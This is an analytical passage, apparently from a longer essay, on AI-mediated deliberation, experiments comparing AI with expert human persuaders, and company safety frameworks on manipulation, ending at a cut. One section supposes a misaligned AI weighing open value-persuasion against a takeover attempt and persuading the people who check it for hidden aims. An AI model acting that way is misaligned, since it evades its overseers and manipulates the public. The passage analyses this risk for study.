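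The published results give some reassurance about vagueness, since outside raters found the machine's statements clearer and more informative than the human mediators' statements. The finding that 96 per cent of statements fell between the members' own positions is less helpful, because a statement that avoids the question would also land in the middle. Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, accept that larger groups might get short, bland statements. They propose dividing 1,000 residents into 100 tables of ten, finding common ground at each table, and then combining the tables in stages. People could inspect the statements at every level, which would make errors easier to find. But if one model drafted the statements at every level, a slight bias could enter at each stage.

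Whoever chooses the candidate statements can also steer a group, since even in a fair election people can only pick from what is on the ballot. *habermas machine*, an explainer on the forum LessWrong, describes a session on compulsory voting from the original study. Under the winning draft, the government would encourage people to vote without forcing them, an idea none of the participants had raised. Four of the five ended up opposing fines for non-voters. A human mediator who thought of that compromise would deserve credit, but whoever controls the drafting model has some control over which compromises a group considers.

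Tessler and colleagues acknowledge in the 2026 article that the only safeguard on the candidate statements was a rule against exact duplicates. They say the candidates would ideally reflect the range of views in the group. They also suggest showing people the machine's predictions of their rankings so that people can correct mistakes, which may be more common for those who write in non-standard English. *Using Collective Dialogues and AI to Find Common Ground* (2025) describes a project with Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders that restricted the model more. The model had to keep participants' own words and phrases, language experts compared its versions with the originals, and a panel from all sides decided whether the final statements were fair.

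Members can steer the process too. Ewa could pretend to find Safeguards intolerable in the hope of getting a draft closer to her own view. Rankings limit the benefit of exaggeration, because her vote counts the same however strongly she feels. But the designers concede that they built the machine on the assumption that people are sincere, and that regular users might learn to manipulate it.

Finally, people's views may move towards whatever draft they read. In about 30 per cent of cases, participants said their view had moved closer to the group's. The designers reply that participants almost never reported unwanted pressure, and that the drafts are proposals people can criticise and reject. These are real protections, but not feeling pressured is weak evidence that people weren't steered. In the Hong Kong experiment on moral judgements, people liked a covertly steering chatbot about as much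 as a neutral one.

A direct test would randomly assign different acceptable drafts to groups with similar starting opinions. For example, some groups of neighbours would see Safeguards and others a draft that kept the ban but allowed rare exceptions. If each group moved towards the draft it saw, the choice of draft would be producing some of the agreement.

### Mediators in live discussion

The closest experiment to this so far is *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* (Parisi, Thain and colleagues, 2026), in which 879 people divided $7,200 of real money among nine charities. Groups of three discussed three charities at a time for five minutes in a text chat. One of its two studies compared facilitators built on three companies' models, and the other compared two styles of facilitation with no facilitator.

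The facilitators did not significantly increase consensus, but they shifted some charities' shares of the money by up to 5.5 percentage points. That figure comes from an exploratory analysis and is the largest of several shifts, so it probably overstates the typical effect. Participants still preferred having a facilitator, mostly because it felt more inclusive, although they contributed no more equally with one than without. They also reported more trust in the process in the same conditions where the facilitators steered the results.

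The failure to increase consensus does not contradict the Habermas Machine's results. These facilitators were general-purpose models given instructions, the discussions were very short, and all groups already had a reason to agree, because agreement gave them more influence over the final payout. The finding about trust is more worrying, and the philosophers Joshua Cohen and Henrik Kugelberg raised a related concern about the Habermas Machine in a 2025 letter to *Science*, which MINT Research's *Letter in Science (2025)* summarises. Participants knew that an algorithm had written the statements, but they may have trusted it because it seemed objective and they misunderstood choices in its design, such as the ranking method. In a full disclosure test, researchers would explain those choices and then ask participants whether they still endorsed the statement.

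Mediation also depends on what the group knows. *Bringing Everyone to the Table* (Alsobay, 2025) reports an experiment in which 1,475 people in 281 groups had to choose the best city for a sporting event. Each member had only some of the relevant facts. An AI facilitator got people to share more facts, but the groups' choices did not significantly improve, and human facilitators did no better. In *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* (2026), a facilitator that addressed the whole group was the best at bringing out the facts about the strongest candidate. Even with that facilitator, most members had the full case for that candidate in only half of the groups. The Habermas Machine does not check facts, so if all five neighbours wrongly believed that families never press patients, their statement could include that mistake.

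An AI could instead help people think before they meet. *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (2026) found signs that this helps groups converge in the discussion that follows. Average opinion changed no more than in the other conditions. The paper presents this as a sign that the AI was not steering people, but an AI that pushed opposing members towards the middle would also leave the average unchanged.

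### Accepting a statement and sharing a value

Ewa can endorse the neighbours' final statement because it reports her objection accurately, protects doctors who share it, and suits her better than Permit. She can still think that every death it permits would be wrong. Her endorsement is a compromise rather than convergence, which fits the designers' definition of common ground. In the 2026 article, Tessler and colleagues describe common ground as propositions that people accept for the purposes of a conversation without necessarily believing them deeply.

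Participants' answers in the original study suggest that acceptance like Ewa's was common. In 60 per cent of cases, people said their view had not changed. In 67 per cent, they said the final group statement expressed their current view better than their own original opinion did. The two groups must overlap, so in at least a quarter of cases people preferred the group's wording for a view they said had not changed.

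Some positions did change, but nearly all the questions concerned policies, and people may change their minds about a policy because they learn of a new option or a new fact. The assembly's shift on national pride comes closest to a change in values, but it was one of the less certain results. The researchers measured positions immediately after each session, so the figures don't show whether people still held their new views on later reflection. There is good evidence that people accept the machine's statements and moderately good evidence that some people's views on policy converge, but the evidence does not show that they come to share values.

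In *Computation and Deliberation* (Communications of the ACM), Henrik Skaug Sætra asks whether the machine merely finds "a linguistic compromise" while the underlying tensions remain. He points out that the study did not measure whether participants came to respect or understand each other. Argyle, Bail and colleagues (2023), in *Leveraging AI for democratic discourse*, tested an AI assistant that suggested better wording during political arguments. It made people more willing to let their opponents speak but did not change their policy positions.

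Palomo Hernández (2025), in *Towards Automating Deliberation?*, objects that the Habermas Machine treats agreement as required, whereas Habermas allowed that good deliberation might end without it. He adds that members never have to justify their views to one another. The second point is correct, and the lack of justification is a serious loss if the aim is shared reasons. The first is less convincing, because a statement can record a disagreement, as the neighbours' statement does.

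To find out what the neighbours share, a researcher could ask each of them separately about a new case, such as a patient with early dementia who is not dying but wants help to end her life before she forgets her family. Their answers should be closer together than before if the discussion changed how they weigh suffering, choice and the wrongness of killing, but Asha and Ewa would probably be as far apart as ever if they had only accepted common terms.

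Acceptance can still give a government authority to act if people know what they are accepting and accept it themselves. *Habermolt* (2026) describes a system in which AI representatives deliberate on people's behalf to save them time, which makes it less clear that those people have accepted anything. Ewa read the statement herself, criticised it and endorsed the result. A government could truthfully say that she had accepted the terms, but not that she had come to approve of assisted dying.

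## Who gains from persuasive AI in a dispute over values

A mediator serves a whole group, but most persuasion in a dispute over values comes from people who want their own side to win. If both sides of the assisted dying debate can hire equally good advocates, neither gains much from them. AI could upset this balance if it argues better than any human a campaign could hire and some people have more control over it than others.

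### AI against the best human persuaders

Kobi Hackenburg, who also led the levers study, and his colleagues compared AI with skilled humans in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*. Between October 2025 and May 2026, 6,923 people took part in nearly 19,000 text conversations without being told whether they were talking to a human or an AI. In the first three of the four experiments, the persuaders argued for one of ten positions on UK policy, and the researchers measured their effect relative to a control group on the same 0 to 100 scale as the levers study.

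The researchers tried to give the humans a good chance of winning. They ran a four-round tournament among 1,154 ordinary people and invited the best to compete. They also recruited 56 elite debaters, including four world champions. The debaters chose the issues themselves, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The professional canvassers came from a British fundraising firm and had typically held about 10,000 canvassing conversations.

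| Human persuaders | Number | Their effect (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary participants | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Tournament winners | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |

Even the most persuasive individual among the laypeople and debaters had an estimated effect of 9.9 points, 4 points below the AI's average in the same experiments.

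The researchers then tried to close the gap by coaching 43 of the debaters. The debaters spent two four-hour sessions with a tool that let them talk to the AI that had beaten them, see how much each of their own conversations had changed someone's mind, and read what the AI would have said at any point. Afterwards they made about 54 per cent more checkable claims per conversation. Their persuasive effect rose by only 1.0 point, which could have been chance, and the AI still led by 4.1 points.

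The AI lost its advantage over the coached debaters when the researchers held it to roughly human speed and length (a difference of 0.0 points, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from −1.7 to 1.6). Normally it replied in under a second with nearly 300 words, while a debater took about a minute and a half to write 54. The restriction also cut the number of checkable claims from about 37 per conversation to about 12. So the AI probably won by supplying more material in the time available, not by finding arguments that the debaters had missed. If that is right, a public debate with equal speaking time would remove much of its advantage, although nobody has tested this outside text.

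In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children, a charity the canvassers' firm had raised money for over seven years. Compared with the control group, canvassers increased the average donation by 6.6 pence and the AI increased it by 21.3 pence. Giving away pennies from a bonus is easier than giving up a month's wages or a religious conviction, so this result is weak evidence about decisions that require a large sacrifice.

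The effects also faded. Five to ten months later, the AI's effect on people's views of the policies had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the humans' from 7.3 to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. About four and a half months after the donation experiment, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new decision to give.

### What the lead is worth to a campaign

Among people who initially opposed a position, 48 per cent supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24 to 34 per cent after talking to humans. Both results include people who would have switched sides anyway, so the difference between them is more informative than either alone.

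Suppose a town has 1,000 supporters and 1,000 opponents of an assisted dying law. The campaign for the law talks to every opponent, and the campaign against it talks to every supporter. Assume that persuasion works as well on this question as on the ten policies and equally well in both directions, and that human persuaders convert 290 people in 1,000, the middle of their range.

| Campaign for the law uses | Campaign against the law uses | Support afterwards |
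|---|---|---|
| AI | Nobody | 1,480 of 2,000 (74%) |
| AI | Human persuaders | 1,190 of 2,000 (60%) |
| Human persuaders | Human persuaders | 1,000 of 2,000 (50%) |
| AI | AI | 1,000 of 2,000 (50%) |

When both campaigns have AI, the town is as evenly split as before, but 960 people have changed sides, which a poll reporting only the totals would not show. Neither campaign has gained, but if one went back to human persuaders, its support would fall to 40 per cent. Both therefore have a reason to keep using AI, which benefits the company that sells it to them.

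The table assumes that everyone listens. In the texting campaign that Tadepalli describes, only 1.7 per cent of targeted voters replied. If 17 of the 1,000 opponents listen, the AI wins over about eight and human persuaders win over four to six. Similarly, an AI with little opportunity to argue had almost no effect in the eight-week field experiment.

The AI's lead is at most about two to one (480 against 240), so a human would do at least as well if twice as many people were willing to listen to them. This may well be true of a parish priest or a family doctor. All the human persuaders in the contest were strangers to the people they talked to, and the researchers caution that the AI's advantage may not hold against persuaders whom people already know and trust.

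### Why cheap persuasion may favour ideologies that spread themselves

The table covers one round of persuasion between two fixed sides. Over generations, people also raise children in their beliefs and decide whom those children may listen to. In 2020 and 2021, AI safety researchers argued that easier persuasion would change which beliefs survive this process.

Their argument starts from differences in how hard ideologies push followers to recruit others and resist doubt. Those that push hardest tend to grow, but their growth is limited because preaching takes time, converts garble the message, and children rebel. AI could weaken all of these limits. An AI tutor or companion can talk to a child for hours every day and never stray from the doctrine. Many believers would willingly use such a system on themselves as well as their children, because they want to keep their faith. Once rival groups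 have equally persuasive systems, parents have another reason to block contact with outsiders, since any stranger online might be another group's AI.

A simple model shows where this could lead. Suppose two ideologies, A and B, divide a population, and a share *x* of people hold A. In each generation, A keeps a share *a* of its children and B keeps a share *b*, and children who leave one ideology join the other. Then

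new *x* = *a* × *x* + (1 − *b*) × (1 − *x*)

and the share holding A eventually settles at

*x* = (1 − *b*) ÷ [(1 − *a*) + (1 − *b*)]

If A keeps 80 per cent of its children and B keeps 70 per cent, A settles at 60 per cent of the population (0.3 ÷ 0.5). In every generation, 20 per cent of A's children and 30 per cent of B's still change sides, so arguments and experience have many chances to change people's minds.

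If only A acquires AI tutors and they raise its retention to 98 per cent, A settles at 0.3 ÷ 0.32, or 94 per cent of the population, and gets most of the way there within five generations. If B acquires them too and both retain 98 per cent, hardly anyone switches, and a population that starts at 60–40 is still at about 57–43 after ten generations. So, regardless of the merits of A and B, either one ideology takes over or the population divides into sealed camps and the split that existed when the technology arrived lasts for centuries.

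One objection is that merits do affect which views win followers. An ideology that promises good harvests loses followers when the crops fail. Such failures limit the spread of false claims about the world, but they limit the spread of values much less, because a harvest can't show that loyalty matters less than freedom.

There is also an evolutionary reason to doubt that people are so easy to keep persuaded. Anyone whom strangers could easily talk into acting against their own interests would have fared badly over human history, so people should have some resistance to persuasion during brief contact with sources they don't trust. The steep fade in the expert contest fits this. But the argument doesn't cover a tutor who has been with a child since the age of five, because the contact is long and the child knows the tutor. No experiment has come close to testing that situation.

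Others reply that this is not peculiar to AI, since mass schooling, printing and radio also changed which values spread most easily. That is true but not very reassuring, because the values that spread best under a new technology need not be ones that people would endorse on reflection. The researchers who made the argument expected gradual change and improving defences, and one of them put the danger at perhaps a tenth of that from AI systems that escape human control. The predicted direction of the effect seems right to the extent that AI raises retention at all. The size of the effect is unknown, because nobody has measured how much an AI tutor changes the chance that a child keeps her parents' beliefs.

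### When persuasion produces agreement and when it divides

The same contrast between one source and several appears over a much shorter period. In the imaginary country, one group rates assisted dying at 70 out of 100 and the other at 30. Suppose an adviser moves its users a fifth of the way from their current view to the view it promotes each month. These figures are invented, and real persuasion fades between conversations, but the pattern does not depend on the exact rate.

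| Who listens to which adviser | First group after a year | Second group after a year | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone uses one adviser that promotes 90 | 89 | 86 | 3 |
| The first group's adviser promotes 90, the second group's promotes 10 | 89 | 11 | 77 |

The advisers in the second row are just as persuasive as the one in the first, and they nearly double the original gap of 40 points. The duty-based and utilitarian chatbots also moved their users' views further apart when the researchers gave the chatbots opposite principles. Persuasive AI therefore brings a country to general agreement on a value only if one source dominates or the rival sources happen to promote the same view.

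Part of the division comes from people's choice of adviser. If everyone listened equally to both advisers, the same arithmetic would bring both groups close to 50. That agreement would be odd, though, because it would depend on where the advisers stood. If one of them moved from 10 to 50, the whole country would drift up to 70.

Factual questions can be an exception, because rival advisers that must argue accurately may bring people closer when one side has better evidence, as the debunking side did under the accuracy rule in the conspiracy experiments. On a pure question of value, no one could verify that either side has such an advantage. If a country with powerful persuaders on both sides became nearly unanimous about whether killing is wrong, an observer should first check whether one persuader had driven out the others. Competition between persuaders protects people from that kind of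 manufactured consensus partly by preventing consensus in general.

### Developers

If one source comes to dominate, the company that builds the AI is an obvious candidate. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* points out that when both sides of a contest rent the same models, power can pass from the users to the suppliers, who decide which positions a model will argue for.

A developer could favor one side without refusing to help the other. In the contest, the AI moved people 4.2 points more at full speed and length than when the researchers restricted it. A developer that gave one campaign full answers and the other shorter ones with fewer facts might create a gap of similar size. The disadvantaged campaign would notice slow replies but might not notice that its arguments contained fewer facts. Such an imbalance can also arise by accident, as when GPT-4o responded to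 the reasons people gave much more often while arguing for one view of feminism than for the other.

A developer probably has more influence over people who never encounter a campaign. If a woman can check her assistant's answers about train times, tax forms and recipes and finds them right, she has some reason to trust what it says about assisted dying, which she can't check. She may also rely on it so heavily for daily tasks that switching to another product would be a nuisance. If the assistant treats personal choice as the natural starting point for every moral question, she may absorb that view without anyone having tried to persuade her.

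Some developers publish the values they aim for, as Anthropic did in the constitution it issued for its model Claude in January 2026. Publication lets users and critics see, and object to, what the company wants the model to care about. It doesn't make users more independent, since they would still be taking their moral starting points from one source.

However, developers may have little commercial reason to convert anyone. A company that trains its assistant on users' approval will tend to get one that gives each user the best case for what she already believes. Such an assistant would leave the two groups in the imaginary country more confident and no closer together. Ordinary market pressure seems to favour this outcome, which is bad for agreement but quite different from a company imposing its values on everyone.

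### Governments

A government can remove the competitors that a company would usually face. In 2017, two chatbots in China, XiaoBing and BabyQ, went offline after giving answers critical of the Communist Party. A state with that power doesn't need an especially persuasive AI, because its citizens have nothing to compare it with. In the model of A and B, such a state both raises the retention of its own ideology and lowers the retention of its rival's.

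A democratic government could take a smaller step in the same direction with good intentions. It might require every assistant to give official guidance on how to cast a ballot, then on vaccines, and later on what the law considers a dignified death. Few people would object to the first, which has a correct answer, but the last depends on values that citizens dispute. Requiring every assistant to give the same answer to it would defeat the purpose of having several companies. State control looks like the route to a single dominant source that is most likely to last, because it works even if people can tell that the AI is biased.

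### Campaigns and the people they replace

A well-funded campaign gains less from AI's persuasive skill than it might expect, because its rivals can buy the same skill. But money still buys an audience and the chance to reach it repeatedly, which matters when only 1.9 points of the original 12.9-point effect survive until the following year. If two campaigns use the same model, the one that can afford to reach people again in the week before the vote has the advantage.

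The clearest losers are people whose influence depends on arguing well. The researchers paid the canvassers £140 an hour, and the AI was more persuasive than they were. A movement that relied on gifted speakers and volunteers would lose an advantage that richer opponents couldn't easily buy. Its members would keep their standing with people who know them, which may become a human advocate's most valuable asset.

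### AI systems with aims of their own

The persuader could also be an AI with a goal its developer never intended. The essay *Partial value takeover without world takeover* argues that such a system might do better by promoting its values openly than by hiding them until it is strong enough to seize control, which is the scenario that discussions of this risk usually imagine. Its deliberately silly example is an AI whose goal is for things to have red vertical stripes near the letter X. The AI could design an appealing flag with stripes and an X, or coin a slang word that suited its purpose. If it already talked to billions of people every day, it could mention the pattern as something stylish people like.

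The argument that an AI may gain more from persuasion than from seizing power rests on expected gains. Suppose, with invented figures, that an AI has one chance in 200 of taking over the world, and would get everything it wants if it succeeded and nothing if it failed. Its expected gain is 0.5 per cent of what it wants. If it instead has a 60 per cent chance of persuading people to shift 2 per cent of human culture towards its values, its expected gain is 1.2 per cent. This comparison favours persuasion only if the AI values partial success in proportion to how much it achieves. A system that cared only about covering every object on Earth in stripes might still prefer to attempt a takeover.

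An AI's open campaign for its values would be easier to spot than a hidden plot, but it could come earlier, from systems far too weak to take over. An AI promoting an odd value, such as a love of stripes, would be at a disadvantage against people promoting family, faith and freedom, which already appeal to almost everyone. An aim that resembles an ordinary human value is a more plausible danger. For example, an AI with the goal of making people depend on it could praise convenience and loyalty.

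Persuasive skill would also help such a system with a much smaller audience, the people who check it for hidden aims. They have to judge what it tells them, and it may need to convince only a few. The expert contest doesn't show how well this would work, because its participants had no training in spotting deception and no particular reason to expect it.

### What weak groups and true claims could gain

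Cheap persuasion also helps people who could not afford the expensive kind. Suppose a small disability-rights group with no paid staff runs the campaign against the assisted dying law. In the town example, its side gets 26 per cent if nobody speaks for it and 50 per cent if it has the same AI as its opponents, which is the largest change in the table. A charity could benefit similarly if the donation result carried over to real fundraising.

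But the disability-rights group still has to find people to listen. AI equalises the quality of arguments but not access to an audience, so whether weak groups gain overall depends on what held them back before. The disability-rights group gains if it had an audience but lacked advocates, and doesn't if newspapers and platforms ignored it.

A similar hope is that people will be more likely to learn the truth when every side has a tireless advocate. An AI that makes 37 checkable claims in 15 minutes could leave people much better informed, and an opposing AI could point out whatever it left out. AI persuasion should be compared with the advocacy people would otherwise hear, much of which is already selective or misleading. In the expert contest, some models were more accurate than the human persuaders and others were far less accurate.

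However, the share of a persuader's claims that were false had almost no correlation with participants' sense that their partner had lied or made things up (*r* = 0.05). False claims were also about as closely associated with persuasion as true ones. Listeners alone therefore give the truth little advantage. Developers or rivals have to supply one, for example through an accuracy rule or a rebuttal that the same people hear.

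### What OpenAI changed in 2025 and 2026

The companies that build these systems are among those who might gain from them, so their own rules matter. Those rules have changed in different directions over the past two years.

OpenAI's original Preparedness Framework, the company's system for tracking severe risks from its models, covered four categories: persuasion, cybersecurity, model autonomy, and weapons such as chemical and biological ones. OpenAI removed persuasion in April 2025. According to *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company would handle that risk through the Model Spec (its document on how models should behave), restrictions on using its tools for political campaigning or lobbying, and investigations of misuse.

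OpenAI said it removed persuasion from its Preparedness Framework because persuasion risks "do not fit the criteria for inclusion". The blogger thezvi called this argument entirely unpersuasive in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* and reported that OpenAI's model o3 had recommended restoring the category. One critic told Fortune (2025) that the removal was a mistake given how persuasive language models were becoming. An AI safety researcher outside OpenAI thought the removal was reasonable because persuasion is hard to test before release and is vaguer than a risk such as help with a chemical attack.

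Much of this disagreement depends on one of OpenAI's criteria, that a tracked risk must be "instantaneous or irremediable". A slow change in a country's values is not instantaneous, but it is harder to say whether it is irremediable. People are usually glad to have a false belief about a tax corrected, but people who have come to hold new values, like Mele's Beth, may see nothing to correct. If the model of sealed camps is even roughly correct, some slow changes in values would meet the criterion.

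OpenAI has since brought manipulation back in another document, its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it wrote to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union. The framework lists harmful manipulation beside cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control, and defines it in terms of influence operations, election interference and other coordinated campaigns. It sets out tiers of capability with examples for the other three risks, but not for manipulation. OpenAI calls its approach to manipulation exploratory and expects monitoring after release to work better than tests beforehand. The company probably brought manipulation back more because of regulation than because it changed its mind about the risk.

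### Google DeepMind and Anthropic

Google DeepMind moved the other way in September 2025, when it added harmful manipulation to its safety framework as a "critical capability level", a threshold at which a model could cause severe harm without extra safeguards (Google DeepMind, 2025). In the April 2026 version of the *Frontier Safety Framework* (Google DeepMind, 2026), a model reaches this level if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior in identified high stakes contexts" and severe harm could reasonably result. Before releasing such a model to the public, the company would have to add safeguards, write a structured case that the remaining risk was acceptable, and review that case internally.

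Google DeepMind calls the threshold exploratory and recommends only moderate security for a model that reaches it, arguing that manipulation does harm slowly and society can defend itself. The company may also consider what other public models can do. If a competitor has already released an equally manipulative model with few safeguards, another one adds less risk. That is reasonable for a single release, but if every company reasoned this way, the least careful one would set the standard for all of them.

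Google DeepMind has done more than the others to publish a way of measuring manipulation by AI. *Protecting people from harmful manipulation* (King, 2026) describes nine studies with more than 10,000 people in the UK, the US and India. The researchers told models to manipulate people about investments or dietary supplements, then measured how often the models used manipulative tactics and whether they changed anyone's behaviour. Success in one area did not predict success in another, and the models were least successful on health. The company used these tests on its model Gemini 3 Pro.

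These results can't be applied to disputes over values, partly because the company defines manipulation as tricking people into harmful choices. A researcher can work out which investment loses money, but what counts as harm is part of the dispute over assisted dying. An adviser that changes a woman's values also changes which choices look harmful to her. King says that the company is exploring ethical ways to study conversations about deeply held personal beliefs. Such studies would be much more relevant to disputes over values.

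The thresholds in Anthropic's voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy cover chemical and biological weapons, misaligned AI in high-stakes settings and automated research, but not manipulation. Anthropic also has a Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy California's law and other regulations. The December 2025 announcement of that framework did not list manipulation among the risks, but by July 2026 Anthropic's description of it included harmful manipulation.

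Anthropic also has rules for Claude's everyday behaviour. Claude's constitution treats being non-manipulative as part of honesty, as thezvi notes in *The Claude Constitution's Ethical Framework*. For elections, Anthropic tests its models with 300 harmful requests, such as for misinformation, and 300 legitimate ones, such as for campaign material. Claude Opus 4.7 responded appropriately to all 600. Anthropic thus leaves honest campaigners free to use the model, which a complete ban on political persuasion would not. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) lists influence operations among the abuses that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026.

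A company's framework is a poor guide to what its models will do. In the experiments, the Google and Anthropic models usually promoted a conspiracy theory when told to. OpenAI's models usually did not, even though OpenAI had dropped persuasion from its main framework.

The frameworks are also designed to catch sudden disasters and misuse by outsiders. OpenAI's definition of severe harm includes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage from a single incident. An assistant that gradually made people across a country care less about dying patients might never cause such an incident. Documents such as the Model Spec and Claude's constitution cover the values assumed in a model's answers instead, and each company writes its own document and can change it at will.

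## Whether persuasive AI would spoil a long period of moral reflection

During a long reflection, people would discuss values with AI systems for generations before taking irreversible steps. If those systems could lead people to almost any conclusion, the reflection might end in firm agreement that was no evidence the conclusion was right. Rules that a company can change at will are weak protection against this, because the reflection is meant to last for centuries.

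### Why persuasion is easier to train than philosophy

The computer engineer Wei Dai argues in *Two Neglected Problems in Human-AI Safety* that it is easier to train an AI to manipulate people's values than to protect people from manipulation. A developer who wants an AI to change people's values can check after each conversation whether the listener has accepted the new values, and reward the AI for succeeding. A developer who wants an AI to protect people has to teach it to tell manipulation from useful discussion, and nobody knows how to score that. People could instead refuse all contact with outsiders, but their moral views would then stop developing.

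Training an AI to persuade is also fairly cheap. In *Risks from AI persuasion*, the AI safety researcher Beth Barnes calculates that $100 million would buy 30 million ten-minute conversations with people paid $20 an hour, who would then report their opinions. That is more than 500 times as many conversations as the levers study used to train the model that picked the most persuasive replies.

A program can check every step of a formal mathematical proof, but there is no agreed test of whether someone is right to be convinced by a moral argument. If a developer asks professional philosophers to grade an AI's moral arguments, the AI will learn to write arguments that philosophers find convincing, and some of those will be bad. Spending more to hire better philosophers wouldn't solve this problem, because their grades would still measure only whether the arguments convinced them.

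Dai has warned for years that AI could be unusually bad at philosophy for this reason. By contrast, the summary of Robert Wiblin's February 2026 interview with MacAskill mentions how "absurdly useful" ChatGPT is for analytic philosophy. But a model that is very useful for finding objections and gaps in logic may still be unable to tell a correct moral theory from an appealing mistake.

This problem could arise even without a hostile developer. Small, carefully chosen changes to a photograph can make image-recognition software misidentify it, and Dai suspects that human values have similar weak points. An AI that sincerely tries to find out what a user most wants, or to settle her moral doubts, might hit on an argument that is wrong but extremely persuasive, and she would probably believe the AI had helped her.

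### An argument that may not be safe to read

Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, thinks that an AI could handle many hard cases as a good personal assistant would, by explaining the options and letting the user decide. In an online exchange, Dai tested this idea with an example. A user is about to make a decision, and her AI receives a message for her from a friend, with a new moral argument about that decision. The AI can't rule out that a hostile AI has already persuaded the friend and is now using him to influence her.

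Shah answered that the AI should tell her about its worry, make sure she understands the risk, and then do what she decides. Dai thought this left her with two bad options. If she reads such messages, she may end up with values that someone else chose for her. If she throws them away, she can no longer discuss philosophy with other people. To avoid both, she needs an AI that can tell honest philosophy from philosophy designed to persuade.

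Shah hoped that AIs would be able to do that, or at least to present the counterarguments just as persuasively. Dai asked how anyone would train an AI to do the first. He said the second had a drawback, because her friends might stop sending her arguments if they expected her AI to talk her into the opposite view.

Shah then proposed, more modestly, that the AI could tell her the letter looked one-sided and that there were persuasive counterarguments she might want to see. Or it could tell her that other letters would have convinced her of the opposite, and ask whether she still wanted to read this one. That amounts to running the opposite-direction test before she reads the letter. Dai replied that people also fall for bad counterarguments, so the AI could truthfully give the same warning about any letter. And if she read the counterarguments her own AI had found, they could mislead her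 just as the letter might.

Dai's reply works against a warning that comes with every letter, but not against one that comes with some kinds of letter more often than others. In this invented example, half the letters are manipulative.

| Manipulative letters with a warning | Honest letters with a warning | Chance that a letter with a warning is manipulative | Chance that a letter without one is manipulative |
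|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 95% | 50% | 50% |
| 95% | 30% | 76% | 7% |

The warning gives her no information in the first row, but in the second she could safely read most of the letters that came without one. Shah's proposal therefore works only if it is harder to write a convincing letter against a sound argument than against an unsound one. In the conspiracy experiments, the truth had some advantage of this kind once the model had to be accurate, but nobody has shown such an advantage for questions of pure value. The experiments on warnings don't settle the matter either.

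Dai and Shah also disagreed about users who want to stop reflecting. Suppose a man asks his AI to make him more faithful to his religion or cause. Shah thought the AI might warn him and then help, because it wouldn't be terrible if only a few people locked in their values. Dai expected the practice to spread, because people who locked in their beliefs would win admiration within their group and others would copy them to keep up. Shah doubted this, partly because the views that win admiration change over time, so anyone seeking status would want to stay flexible. That is a good answer if people plan ahead, but Dai thinks most people don't.

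### Three estimates of the danger

Both men compared persuasion with the more familiar danger that AI systems will pursue goals their users never intended. Avoiding that danger is the problem of alignment, which in the narrow sense means getting an AI to try to do what its users want. The estimates below concern existential catastrophe, the permanent loss of most of what humanity could have achieved. The last column shows what each estimate would imply if the risk from misaligned AI were 10 per cent.

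| Who made the estimate | Risk from persuasion compared with misalignment | Implied risk |
|---|---|---|
| Shah | 100 times smaller | 0.1% |
| Barnes | About 10 times smaller | 1% |
| Dai | Between equal and 5 times smaller | 2% to 10% |

Shah called his figures very fake, and admitted that if they had come out the other way, he would have distrusted them rather than changed his mind. But he gave reasons for a low estimate: people would have to choose to use AI for persuasion, attack would have to beat defence (or people neglect defence), and the damage would have to be bad enough to ruin the future. He also thought that with a little discussion he could come up with 10 to 300 other risks that sounded about as plausible, and they can't all be likely.

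Part of the gap may arise because Shah counted only catastrophes that would have been avoided if someone had solved persuasion and changed nothing else. A society so badly organised that persuasion ruined it would probably have failed in some other way. Suppose persuasion helps ruin 2 futures out of 100, but nine-tenths of those would have been ruined anyway. On Shah's definition the risk is 0.2 per cent, although persuasion contributed to ten times as many failures. Barnes similarly suggests that persuasion across society might play a significant part in a quarter of the scenarios people usually describe as alignment failures.

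Experiments since then have strengthened one step in Shah's argument, because campaigns already use AI to persuade and it works once people are listening. They provide little evidence for or against the other two steps. Most measured effects shrink within months, and nobody has tested an AI adviser that renews the effect every evening for years. Shah's figure seems to reflect too much confidence, given how little anyone knows about that case. Dai's upper figure requires the damage to be both widespread and permanent, and there is no direct evidence of that.

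### When the AI does what people ask

Barnes's *Risks from AI persuasion* mostly considers whether dangerous persuasion will arrive before AI systems capable of scheming for power, but she came to think this was the wrong scenario to concentrate on. She writes in the essay that the bigger risk may be that people solve alignment in a narrow sense but are not "philosophically competent" enough to stop persuasive AI from damaging their reflection.

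A man might ask his AI for the best case for what he already believes, and a campaigner might ask for the argument most likely to win over his neighbours. After fifty years of such requests, a country could have argued a great deal and reflected very little, even if every AI had done exactly what its user wanted.

In the discussion of Dai's *The Argument from Philosophical Difficulty* (2019), Shah was optimistic that an AI which accepts correction from careful human overseers could help them work out which influences corrupt people's values. Dai objected that such an AI would have to keep asking its overseers questions, and that these questions might themselves change the overseers' values. Shah suggested that the AI could hold back risky questions until it and the overseers had a theory of which ones were dangerous.

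That theory would belong to metaphilosophy, the study of what philosophy is and what makes philosophical reasoning correct. Dai argued that if people have made little progress on metaphilosophy by the time AI reaches human level, AI probably won't help much with it either. Shah saw no reason to believe this. He said humans are only just capable of philosophy, so AI might have more room to improve on them there than in technology, though he called this intuition fragile and probably wrong. Neither had much evidence. Dai's claim seems too strong as a general rule, because a model good at finding flaws in arguments could also find them in arguments about philosophical method. But the overseers would still need a way to recognise a correct theory when the AI offered one.

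In *Wei Dai's Shortform*, Dai says that defending people against AI persuasion may require solving metaphilosophy, which could take at least several decades, and that AI development may therefore need to pause for about as long. Critics have replied that many people will judge any theory of good reasoning by whether it supports what they already believe. If so, everyone would accept the theory only through the kind of persuasion it was meant to guard against. Dai concedes that this is quite plausible, but hopes that a good theory would appeal to people before they work out which of their beliefs it undermines.

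### Whether free reflection would converge

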